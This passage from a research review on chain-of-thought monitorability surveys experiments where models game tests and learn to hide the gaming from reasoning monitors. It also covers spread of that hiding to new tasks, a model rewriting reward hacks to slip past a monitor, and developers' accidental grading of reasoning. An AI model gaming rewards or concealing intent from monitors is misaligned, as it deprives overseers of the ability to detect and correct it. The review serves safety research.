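| Corrected step | One comparison and 32 continuations, or roughly 100,000 tokens | A reference solution | Reinforces the text before the error |
| Hint | One extra pass over the turn | A way to find bad turns and write hints | May remove expressions of doubt |

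The estimate for pivotal token search is based on an assumed 4,000-token trace, and the estimate for corrections is based on Yang and colleagues' average of nearly 7,000 tokens per attempt. Step-DPO takes much less compute than pivotal token search because a judge finds the step, but that step may not have affected the outcome.

A hint is the obvious first choice for a fault that a program can detect and that earns the model no reward, such as calling a missing tool. Measured pairs are worth the extra work when the fault is planning to game a test, because the developer needs to know that the preferred step leads to less gaming. Pairs and corrections go out of date as the policy changes, so the developer has to collect new ones during a long run. If the outcome reward still favors gaming, later reinforcement learning can undo any of this fine-tuning.

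RECAP's results are based on final answers, so they show a change in behavior. The experiments with pairs, corrected steps and hints measured accuracy or general quality, and none tested whether a model trained not to write a plan would still carry it out.

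## What happens when visible intent is penalized

According to later papers, Baker and colleagues found in March 2025 that a model penalized for writing about reward hacking can stop writing about it and keep hacking. The incentives favor this whenever a model can game a test almost as well without a written plan. But the model also has to discover this behavior during training, and how readily that happens depends on the task, the monitor and the rest of the reward.

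### Three tasks that pay for gaming

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks whose rewards are easy to earn dishonestly:

- In the Python task, the model solves short programming problems. It sees two tests and earns the reward by passing them. A hidden third test shows whether the program works in general or only on the two visible tests.
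- In the mathematics task, the model answers hard questions, and the checker accepts any negative number as well as the right answer.
- In the Lean task, the model translates a mathematical statement into Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The translation only has to compile, so an empty statement unrelated to the original also earns the reward.

The team also made sure that the models would try the first two loopholes. They fine-tuned the Python model on programs that game the visible tests, and added a hint to the mathematics task's instructions that negative answers earn more reward.

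The monitor was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model the team trained on Python and mathematics. It read the problem and the chain of thought, but not the final answer, and judged whether the model was gaming. In the Python task, passing the visible tests earned a reward of 1. The monitor added 1 if it detected no gaming and subtracted 1 if it did.

The team compared five rewards. In the table below, "correct verdicts" is a bonus for each rollout the monitor judges correctly, which the developer can give only if they already know the right verdict. "Mutual information" is a bonus for reasoning that predicts the answer. The figures are averages over the last 100 training steps of three runs, or two for Lean.

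| Reward | Python: gaming | Python: monitor right | Math: gaming | Math: monitor right | Lean: gaming | Lean: monitor right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 95.7% | 92.5% | 99.1% | 31.9% | 85.1% | 16.0% |
| Task + monitor | 72.0% | 28.5% | 96.9% | 6.4% | 98.4% | 0.8% |
| Task + monitor + mutual information | 11.9% | 88.9% | 1.3% | 94.3% | 25.8% | 51.2% |
| Task + monitor + correct verdicts | 5.5% | 94.4% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 6.3% | 80.8% |
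| Honest success only | 7.0% | 92.1% | 2.6% | 90.2% | 7.2% | 78.7% |

On the Python task, the monitor's penalty reduced gaming for about the first 400 of the 1,500 training steps, and a developer who stopped there would have reported that it worked. Gaming then returned, and this time the model deceived the monitor.

With the penalty, gaming on this task ended at 72% instead of 96%, and the share of genuine solutions rose from 3% to 25%. But the penalty also left the developer without a working monitor. It barely reduced gaming on mathematics, and gaming on Lean was more common with the penalty than without it. In the mathematics runs with the penalty, the monitor correctly judged 6.4% of rollouts, while 96.9% of all rollouts were gamed, so it caught at most 7% of the gaming.

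Three other models also gamed the Python task with and without the penalty. Gemma-4-12B, from a different model family, ended up gaming 97.6% of Lean rollouts with the penalty and 83.2% without it.

A better monitor helped in some runs. For the mathematics task, the team replaced the monitor with Llama-3.1-8B and rewrote its instructions to describe the loophole, which cut its false alarms from 53.1% to 13.4%. The model then stayed mostly honest in two of three runs. In the third, it learned to deceive this monitor too and gamed nearly every question. Three runs are too few to say how much protection a better monitor gives. A developer who knows the loophole well enough to describe it to the monitor could also usually close it instead.

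### Obfuscation with no penalty at all

The "task only" row is more surprising because the monitor became unreliable on mathematics and Lean even though the reward did not depend on its verdict. It missed at least two thirds of the gaming on mathematics and four fifths on Lean.

A likely reason is that the reward did not require the reasoning to match the answer. Writing down a negative number requires no reasoning, so the model could earn the reward whatever its chain of thought contained. The monitor's penalty then made an existing problem worse.

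In Python, the apparent exception, the monitor was still right 92.5% of the time, but 95.7% of those rollouts were gamed, so a monitor that flagged everything would have been more accurate. This monitor was also instructed to count reasoning without a detailed general solution as gaming, and the model wrote little reasoning. A judge gave the reasoning 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 4 for how fully it explained the answer. The monitor may therefore have been flagging thin reasoning rather than open admissions of gaming.

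A chain of thought may not stay informative even if nobody has trained on it. If gaming raises the outcome reward, developers have to measure monitorability during training, whether or not they penalize visible intent.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Anwar and colleagues' remedy is to reward the model for reasoning that reveals what it is about to do. They measure this with the mutual information $I(O;Z\mid X)$, which is how much knowing the chain of thought $Z$ reduces our uncertainty about the output $O$ when we already know the prompt $X$.

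GRPO already samples a group of rollouts for each prompt, 16 in these experiments, so the estimate needs no extra sampling. For output $o_i$ with chain of thought $z_i$, it is

$$\hat I_i=\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid z_i,x)-\log\frac1{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\pi_\theta(o_i\mid z_k,x)$$

The first term is the log-probability of the output after its own reasoning. The second uses its average probability after all 16 chains of thought. The team divides the difference by the length of the output and turns it into a reward with a ceiling:

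$$R_{\text{MI}}=\min(a\hat I_i,\,b)$$

Suppose a 40-token program has a probability of 0.4 after its own reasoning and 0.05 on average. The difference in log-probability is $\ln 8\approx2.08$, or 0.052 per token. With the Python settings of $a=20$ and $b=0.5$, the reward would be 1.04, but it is capped at 0.5. If the program is equally likely after any other reasoning, the reward is zero. The method needs no labels or monitor, and it doesn't specify which behavior the reasoning should reveal.

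The reward totals show why this reduces gaming on the Python task. An honest solution that passes earns up to $1+1+0.5=2.5$, open gaming earns $1-1+0.5=0.5$, and hidden gaming earns about $1+1+0=2$. Honest work therefore has the highest average reward if it passes the tests more than half the time, and a model trained on honest success alone solved 78% of the problems.

In mathematics, the same calculation favors hidden gaming. Honest answers were right only 19% of the time, and the bonus was capped at 0.1. If a passing answer earns a reward of 1, honest work earns about 0.29 before the monitor's verdict. Hidden gaming earns about 0.52, even after subtracting 0.48 for the negative mutual information that the team measured in the runs with only the monitor's penalty. Yet gaming never became widespread. The bonus probably steered the model toward honest reasoning before hidden gaming was common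 enough for training to reinforce it. This is weaker protection than giving honesty the highest reward, because a model that trains longer or explores more might still learn to game.

The bonus also lowered performance. With it, the model solved 71% of the Python problems, 19% of the mathematics questions and 23% of the Lean translations, compared with 78%, 24% and 34% when only honest success was rewarded. The settings $a$ and $b$ needed tuning for each model. When $b$ was too high, a 3-billion-parameter model raised its mutual information by writing degenerate text that often contained no working program.

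### Weaker results on Lean

On Lean, the bonus cut gaming from 98.4% to 25.8%, but the monitor was right only 51.2% of the time. A monitor that never flagged anything would have been right about 74% of the time. When gaming is rare, a monitor can be highly accurate without catching any of it, so the monitor's 94.3% accuracy on mathematics is weak evidence that it would detect the gaming that remains.

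The scores for how fully the reasoning explains the answer are better evidence. Compared with training on the task reward alone, they rose from 0.81 to 2.60 on Python, from 2.13 to 3.33 on mathematics and from 0.98 to 2.47 on Lean. But these scores can also mislead, because with only the monitor's penalty, the mathematics score was almost as high, at 3.27, even though the monitor missed nearly all of the gaming.

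A formula in the same paper helps explain why the bonus can fall short. If $Y$ is the thing the monitor looks for, such as gaming, and it depends only on the prompt and the output, then the information that helps the monitor is

$$I(Y;Z\mid X)=I(O;Z\mid X)-I(O;Z\mid X,Y)$$

The bonus rewards the first term on the right. The second term is what the reasoning reveals about the output apart from $Y$, and a rise in it can raise the bonus without helping the monitor. For example, if the reasoning reveals which of four equally likely algorithms a program will use, but gaming is equally common with all four, the reasoning carries two bits of information about the program and none about gaming. When the monitor's penalty applied, mutual information and monitor accuracy rose and fell together on Python (a rank correlation of 0.93) and mathematics (0.87), but not on Lean ($-0.10$), where the extra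 information in the reasoning apparently wasn't about gaming.

### Can a model game the bonus?

Copying the output into the chain of thought doesn't explain the results, although it is the simplest way to make an output predictable. On Lean, 53% of the chains of thought contained the complete final answer, compared with none after training on honest success. But the model often used the copy as a draft and sometimes corrected it, and deleting the copied text changed the monitor's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

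Small models may fail to infer what the bonus rewards. To test this, the team trained GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, for 500 steps on graduate-level science questions. In one version of the instructions, they told the model that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. In another, they described the estimate itself and how to exploit it.

| Instructions | Answer copied at least twice | Judged as explicit gaming | Mutual information |
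|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.051 |
| Told what the evaluator rewards | 55.1% | 0.9% | 0.064 |
| Told how to exploit the estimate | 26.0% | 1.1% | 0.058 |

Anwar and colleagues conclude that gaming was rare and made no meaningful difference to mutual information, which seems a little generous. When the model was told what the evaluator rewards, repeated copying became about 15 times as common and the mutual information estimate rose by a quarter. The judge also counted only gaming that the model visibly intended, which is a weak test for hidden intent. Still, the model gained little, because an answer that many of the 16 rollouts share is predictable from all of their reasoning and earns no bonus.

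A more basic limitation is that the estimate uses the trained model's own probabilities, so it rewards reasoning that is informative to that model, whether or not anybody else can follow it. The team looked for this in a fourth task, simple equations, where the model earned a reward for convincing the monitor that it would get the answer wrong. With the bonus, a 3-billion-parameter model stopped trying to deceive the monitor in only one of five runs. The run with the highest mutual information produced reasoning that the monitor couldn't follow, though accuracy on the equations collapsed. Computing the estimate with another model's probabilities might prevent this, but the team didn't try it.

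In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a follow-up that uses the bonus as a separate training stage. This stage improved monitorability in three models whose chains of thought had become less informative, including one that had been trained against a monitor. The damage from a penalty may therefore be partly reversible if the developer knows about it.

### Carrying over to new tasks

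Obfuscation is harder to contain if it spreads beyond the tasks where the model learned it. Another 2026 experiment tested whether it does, using four sets of multiple-choice questions that leak extra information, such as a grader's incorrect scores or the answer the user believes. The researchers told the model to ignore the leak but rewarded it for using the leak, and a second model penalized any admission of doing so. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on three of the sets plus some ordinary questions, then tested them on the fourth set and on questions where the user holds a dangerous medical belief.

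When the penalty applied to the chain of thought, the models used the leak almost every time on the training tasks, and the monitor flagged almost none of it. The same happened on the held-out tasks, including the medical questions, although the models had not been trained on them.

In other runs, the penalty applied only to the summary that the user sees after the chain of thought. The chain of thought stopped showing the gaming anyway, on both the training tasks and new ones. Drori and colleagues had reported in 2025 that output penalties can have this effect on training tasks.

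Two explanations are plausible. First, the same parameters produce the chain of thought and the summary, so behavior learned in one can spread to the other. Second, the summary depends on the chain of thought, so a model that never mentions the leak in its reasoning is less likely to mention it in the summary. GRPO then reinforces the reasoning that omits the leak along with the summary that omits it.

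This matters because developers routinely train on the output users see, even when they don't train on the reasoning. But the experiment combined a strict penalty on the summary with a reward for gaming. If gaming isn't rewarded, a model can avoid the penalty by behaving well.

The published graphs show the clearest of four runs, so they establish that obfuscation can spread but not how often it does. The transfer was weaker when the researchers removed the special formatting around the leaked information, and for Qwen3-8B it appeared with only two of the four held-out sets. The models didn't need written reasoning to use the leak, so the results may not extend to behavior that requires planning.

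### When the behavior needs written reasoning

In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues argue that the most important factor is whether a model needs to reason in writing, because a monitor can then read that reasoning. Dhoot reports replicating the effect in eleven models. The models readily followed simple hints, even incorrect ones, without having to say so, but when using a hint required real computation, they had to write it down.

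This fits the experiments above, where gaming took almost no thought. Even honest work on the Python task hardly depended on the chain of thought. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 68.4% of the problems without written reasoning and 69.4% with it. In the incentive arithmetic, hidden gaming therefore kept nearly all of its reward. A plan to deceive a code reviewer over fifty turns would probably lose much more of its reward if it had to stay hidden.

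Necessity doesn't guarantee that the monitor learns what it needs, though. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the chain of thought as well as the prompt can raise the accuracy of even an ideal monitor by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$$

With 0.02 nats of information about gaming (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the gain is at most 20 percentage points. If a model needs its chain of thought for the task, $I(O;Z\mid X)$ is above zero, but the information may be about an aspect of the output other than gaming, as in the example of the four algorithms.

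A real monitor does worse than an ideal one. It may fail to predict from the reasoning what the model will do, or it may predict correctly and then misjudge whether the action counts as gaming. Anwar and colleagues expect misjudgment to be the bigger problem with current models. If they are right, clearer definitions and stronger monitors should help.

A penalty can also affect reasoning that the model needs. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy et al., 2025) found that penalizing specific strings in such reasoning removed the strings but not the underlying reasoning. The effect generalized to related strings that training had never penalized.

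### How well models control their reasoning

Another reason for optimism is that models are bad at deliberately changing what they write in their chain of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to avoid certain keywords or use only lowercase letters. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to follow the instruction, then continued to fail.

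Larger models had somewhat more control, and longer reasoning reduced it. In one 7-billion-parameter model, control fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models they were being monitored increased their control only slightly.

These results are compatible with the penalty experiments because the two measure different things. A model that can't leave out a word when asked can still learn to do so, without deliberate control, if thousands of updates make the word less likely. OpenAI similarly warns that monitorability could still decline through direct training pressure on the chain of thought. Low control is more reassuring about the risk that a model decides by itself, during use, to hide something.

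Even that reassurance has weakened since March. By November, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), also from OpenAI, had reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data *can* increase control over the reasoning, and that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve what models can do without writing any reasoning. They expect both trends to make more capable models harder to monitor through their chains of thought, although neither control over the reasoning nor ability without it is a perfect proxy for monitorability.

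In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also conclude from tests by the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

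Models' growing ability to reason without writing matters most for penalties on visible intent. As models can do more without writing, fewer kinds of gaming will need a written plan, and hiding the plan will reduce performance less. The argument that gaming requires a written plan therefore has to be rechecked for each new model.

### Gains from outcome-only training

Reinforcement learning on outcomes can also make reasoning *more* revealing. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following or mixtures of these, rewarding only accuracy and format. It mostly measured monitorability by planting hints in test questions and having a monitor read the chain of thought. The score is the share of hint-influenced answers that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced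 answers that it leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags 80% of the influenced answers and leaves 75% of the others unflagged scores 0.6. One that flags everything scores zero, which avoids the problem with plain accuracy on Lean.

| Training data | Best gain, steps 0–300 | Further gain, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction-following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
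| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain in monitorability came early, though the figures for the first 300 steps are probably somewhat too high because they take the best of several noisy measurements. Training Qwen3-4B on science made it less monitorable on code, and training on very hard problems produced almost no gain. Better task performance didn't reliably go with better monitorability.

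Xiong and colleagues looked for the cause and found that the models' responses had become less varied and that the models paid more attention to the prompt. They did not find that answers depended more strongly on the written reasoning. The gain may therefore be fragile, since a model whose answer doesn't depend on its reasoning can change the reasoning with little effect on its answers. They did not test whether the gain would persist under a penalty.

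Ordinary training can also raise or lower monitorability within one model. Dhoot tested OLMo-3, an open model with public checkpoints, at four stages of training by planting a wrong answer in the prompt. After supervised fine-tuning, the model hid the planted answer's influence in 43% of the cases where it followed that answer. After preference optimization, it did so in more than 50% of such cases, and reinforcement learning on outcomes barely changed the rate. The test covered one model family and one kind of hint, so the order of the stages may not matter in the same way elsewhere.

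*Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) found that leading models are generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. But length is a poor guide to monitorability once a model has been trained against the monitor. In Anwar and colleagues' Python runs, the models that deceived the monitor wrote the longest chains of thought.

### Where the conditions differ

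The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments rewarded different things.

| Experiment | Does the reward pay for the hidden behavior? | Penalty on admissions | Does the behavior need written reasoning? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues, Python | Yes | Chain of thought | No | Gaming fell, then returned hidden |
| Anwar and colleagues, math and Lean | Yes | None | Probably not | Gaming became hard to detect |
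| Held-out tasks | Yes | Chain of thought or summary | No | Hiding spread to new tasks |
| Dhoot's replication, hard hints | No training | None | Yes | Models wrote the reasoning down |
| Xiong and colleagues | No planted loophole | None | Varied | Monitorability usually rose early |

The reward column seems to matter most. Outcome-only training made the reasoning more revealing in Xiong and colleagues' experiments and less revealing on Anwar and colleagues' mathematics task, and neither penalized the reasoning. One difference is that the mathematics task had a loophole that rewarded any negative number. Another is difficulty, because Anwar and colleagues kept only questions that a reference model solved less than 10% of the time, and Xiong and colleagues found that very hard problems add little monitorability. No experiment varied the loophole and the difficulty separately, so we can't tell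 how much each contributed.

The size of the effects won't carry over to large commercial models. Most of these models had between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters, and the monitors were small too. The loopholes were simple, and on two tasks the researchers helped the models find them. In real training, gaming may be rare and complicated, which would give models less gaming from which to learn obfuscation. It may also be more varied than any monitor's instructions cover. The 400-step figure depends on the learning rate, the size of the penalty and how often the model tries hidden gaming.

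These incentives apply to models of any size. A larger model is more likely to succeed at honest work, so it has less incentive to hide its intent, but it is also better at acting without a written plan, which makes hiding easier. Experiments on small models can't determine which effect is stronger.

The experiments by Anwar and colleagues and those on the held-out tasks also gave one verdict per rollout, so they don't directly test step-level penalties. Penalizing only the flagged sentence would probably make that sentence disappear sooner, but it wouldn't change the reward for hidden gaming.

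## Reasoning graded by accident at Anthropic and OpenAI

In those experiments, researchers deliberately applied strong penalties to the reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI have both discovered that they accidentally put weaker pressure on their own models' reasoning. Their disclosures are the best evidence so far from large commercial models, although neither company set out to measure how much pressure a chain of thought can withstand.

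### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected customers could use at the time. A technical error had given reward code access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were operating graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. Anthropic had trained two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, with the same error in place.

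Exposing reasoning to the reward code doesn't necessarily change the reward. Code that only compares a finished spreadsheet with a key, for example, gives the same score whatever the reasoning contains. The 8% is therefore an upper limit on how often this error changed the reward. But in some cases the exposed reasoning reached preference models, which score text by how much people would probably like it. A preference model may well give a lower score to a rollout whose reasoning admits to a shortcut, even if nobody intended it to grade the reasoning.

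Anthropic's policy is not to train against monitors that read the chain of thought or the model's internal activations. In April it listed two exceptions: this error, and the use of filters with access to the reasoning to help select some transcripts for supervised fine-tuning. It also doesn't train directly against the monitors that watch its reinforcement learning, though it acts on what they find, for example by fixing a faulty reward.

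One of Anthropic's tests suggests why this restraint matters. The company took transcripts of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably detected and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to be less noticeable. After one rewrite, the monitor still detected every hack often enough to rate it a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 rewrites and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold.

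Anthropic didn't know in April whether the error had changed how Mythos Preview reasons. One warning sign was its result on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. But it was also much more capable than those models, so the increase may not be due to the error. In another test, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase didn't hurt its performance in mathematics. This makes a hidden code in its mathematical reasoning unlikely, but the test can't detect what the model leaves out of its reasoning.

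In August, Anthropic published new estimates covering more models. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes them and calls them lower bounds.

| Model | April disclosure | August estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Affected, no figure | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | – | 2.7% |

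The estimate for Mythos Preview fell, possibly because Anthropic counted differently, but the problem affected more models than previously thought. Anthropic also admitted that it had found more leaks after believing almost all of them were gone. Webull, an online broker with a news service, reports that new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

According to thezvi, Anthropic now believes that the leaks substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, as reflected in SHADE-Arena, although it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. If so, exposing about one episode in twenty was already too much. I would want to see a copy of the model trained without the leaks before relying on that, because greater capability could also explain the SHADE-Arena result. Anthropic also raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but its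 stated reason was recent cybersecurity incidents, not the leaks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### How hard the errors were to catch

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, is the sharpest criticism of Anthropic. It lists three incidents. Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4 to oversight during training, apparently because its staff had no clear agreement on whether to avoid this. A separate technical error then exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The third incident was the error that Anthropic disclosed in April.

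Redwood argues that somebody could have caught the largest error by reading exactly what the reward function received for 100 random samples. If a share $f$ of episodes is exposed, the chance that at least one of them is among the 100 is

$$1-(1-f)^{100}$$

At a rate of 8%, 100 samples would have contained at least one exposed episode 99.98% of the time, so the audit would almost certainly have worked for Mythos Preview, provided that whoever read the samples knew exposed reasoning was a fault. Redwood also thinks that a few hours of work should have revealed the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This now looks too optimistic for Opus 4.6. At the 0.2% rate that Anthropic estimated in August, 100 samples would have contained an exposed episode only 18% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding one would have required about 1,500 samples.

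Redwood's other suggestion works better for rare leaks because it can be automated. A program takes a finished rollout, changes only the chain of thought, and recomputes the reward. If the reward changes, the reasoning is affecting it. Some graders give slightly different scores each time, so the program has to score both versions repeatedly and compare the averages. Redwood guesses that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty training environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, though it stresses that it is speculating about Anthropic's internal processes.

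The criticism is more about carelessness than about damage to these particular models. Anthropic's case that Mythos Preview is safe doesn't depend much on reading its reasoning, and Anthropic doesn't consider such monitoring a reliable way to detect harmful attempts in general. It claims only that if a topic doesn't appear legibly in the reasoning, the model probably isn't working through it in many sequential steps. Redwood worries that the same kind of mistake could contaminate the evaluations that developers will use to decide whether much more capable models are safe.

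In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made a similar mistake.

### OpenAI's grader

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought and ran it on past training. OpenAI found that graders could read the reasoning in some of the reinforcement learning for recent models. These graders are language models that score rollouts, and the scores feed into the reward. OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of the rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

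Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's argument that the accidental grading did little harm. OpenAI had two main pieces of evidence. First, showing graders the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores. Second, the monitorability score from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which measures how well a monitor can detect certain behavior from the reasoning, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. As a smaller check, OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found that Instant's monitorability score was unaffected.

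The Redwood reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about deploying the models. A large, obvious loss of monitorability would probably have shown up in one of the two measurements.

The remaining concern is that training may have suppressed a rare kind of reasoning. Suppose the model mentions a power-seeking aim in 0.1% of the rollouts that the affected grader scores, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. The model could learn during training to stop mentioning the aim. The average effect on the grader's scores would be tiny, and the monitorability score would stay the same because the rest of the reasoning hadn't changed. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that training suppressed mentions of such aims or of something similarly concerning.

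Even then, a monitor would probably still notice if the model set out to do damage, because the model would have to reason about the damaging action itself. But the developer would lose an early sign that the model has bad aims. The model might also misbehave in subtle ways without writing about it, and its outputs could pass the problem on to later models. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered the scenario unlikely, but couldn't share their reasons.

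Someone inside the company could check this scenario fairly easily. If 0.1% of rollouts contain such a statement, a sample of 3,000 from before the affected training has a 95% chance of containing at least one. The reviewer thinks OpenAI's staff or their monitors may already have read enough rollouts to rule it out, but the public evidence doesn't settle it.

### Estimating the pressure

To estimate how much the grader could have mattered, Redwood starts with the smallest effect OpenAI's measurements could detect. OpenAI found that graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two versions of the blind grader with slightly different instructions agreed with each other. If rewording the instructions changes 3% of verdicts, a further 1% changed by seeing the reasoning could easily go unnoticed. Redwood cautiously assumes that each change due to the reasoning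 moves the score from one end of the scale to the other.

The size of the training run is also unknown, since OpenAI treats it as commercially sensitive. Redwood guesses that it might have involved ten trillion tokens. The amount of text whose reward depended on the reasoning is then at most

$$10^{13}\times0.015\times0.01=1.5\times10^{9}$$

or 1.5 billion tokens. If seeing the reasoning changed only 0.1% of verdicts, which Redwood considers plausible, the figure would be 150 million.

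The reviewer mainly worries that even this small fraction of the run may involve more reinforcement learning, on a smarter model, than almost any published experiment on how fast monitorability declines. But for the scenario with power-seeking aims, Redwood multiplies 1.5% by 0.1% and gets $1.5\times10^{-4}$ instead of $1.5\times10^{-5}$. The larger number is for the 1% case. The rare admissions would therefore appear in about 150 million tokens of rollouts, a tenth of what the reviewer's comparison assumes.

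It may also be better to count scores than tokens, since the grader gives each rollout one score regardless of length. If rollouts average 10,000 tokens, 150 million tokens amount to 15,000 scores. A small experiment with 1,500 updates and 512 rollouts per update uses 768,000 scores. By this count, the accident looks less threatening than it does from the token estimate.

On the other hand, the way training processes rewards could make a weak influence stronger. Redwood assumes that training pressure is proportional to the effect on the reward, so an effect one ten-thousandth as large needs ten thousand times as many rollouts. This holds for the plain policy gradient with small updates, but GRPO's normalization removes the size of a penalty. If seven of eight rollouts tie and the eighth gets a slightly lower reward because it mentions a bad aim, its advantage is about $-2.6$. If OpenAI's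 training normalizes rewards like this, a barely measurable preference in the grader could have a large effect on groups that would otherwise be tied.

OpenAI also ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change the reasoning. In all but one, more samples were under pressure than in the training of any affected released model, and the properties it studied didn't change substantially. The reviewer found this compelling for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but wanted OpenAI to test rare remarks about bad aims directly, because they might respond at a different speed. The reviewer also made the simpler request that OpenAI report the average difference between the scores of graders that see the reasoning and graders that don't, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. That would replace the assumed 1% with a measurement.

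How convincing this evidence is depends partly on how much one trusts OpenAI. Redwood considers it very reasonable if the undisclosed details support OpenAI's conclusion, but not at all convincing if one assumes that OpenAI reported selectively. OpenAI did add answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing.

### Other pressures on the reasoning

Even if developers prevented every accident of this kind, the reasoning would still be under pressure from training. Redwood thinks two other influences may well matter more than a tiny amount of accidental grading. One is the spillover from training on outputs, described in the previous section. The other is that developers often train a new model on text from an earlier one, and if the earlier model learned to leave things out of its reasoning, the new model can learn to do the same.

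Anthropic describes such a chain in its own models. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. That incentive can affect later models even if nobody makes a new mistake. An accident is also hard to undo, because removing the faulty grader doesn't remove its influence from transcripts that developers have already collected.

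Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that Anthropic's models write down considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that the accidents aren't the main reason. He thinks Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its output, and sometimes thinks in the output. Training that makes the output look good would then shape the reasoning too. This is a guess, but it fits the experiments in which a penalty on the summary also changed the chain of thought.

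He also expects training against the chain of thought to affect mainly what a model *tends* to write down, and not to make it much better at thinking without writing. If he is right, small accidents should do little harm to the monitoring of long, complicated plans, but more harm to the incidental remarks that reveal what a model is aiming for. The reviewer of OpenAI's evidence worried about losing these same remarks.

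### What developers and researchers recommend

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from organizations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, had listed many of these pressures in July 2025. Besides direct grading and spillover from outputs, the paper describes a slower form of pressure. If developers repeatedly use a monitor to find and fix loopholes, the loopholes that survive from one training run to the next will tend to be those the monitor misses. Even Anthropic's practice of acting on its monitors' findings without training on them could therefore have some effect over many models. The paper also says that nobody understands well how much pressure is permissible.

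They want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results with each model, and take them into account when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability declines during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint. But they don't recommend a ban on grading reasoning. If supervising the reasoning greatly improved a model's behavior and made it only slightly harder to monitor, they think a developer could reasonably accept the tradeoff.

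The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, is a little firmer in its *Issue Brief* (2026). It advises developers, all else being equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice", because a monitor is useful only while the reasoning corresponds to what the model does. The Forum also declines to recommend that companies publish raw reasoning, since public attention would push them to clean it up. Korbak and colleagues saw the same danger but took no position. Like them, the Forum leaves room for supervising the reasoning if later research shows that the safety benefits are worth it.

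This exception matters to anyone who wants to remove a reasoning pattern, because step-level penalties supervise the steps. The accidents provide little support for using it. They show that some pressure may go unnoticed, but the graders weren't meant to improve the reasoning, so there was no benefit to weigh against the damage.

Keeping the raw reasoning private also means that outsiders have to rely on what companies disclose. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a standard set of disclosures. Developers would give third parties access to the reasoning, along with relevant facts about the model's architecture, and would report four properties:

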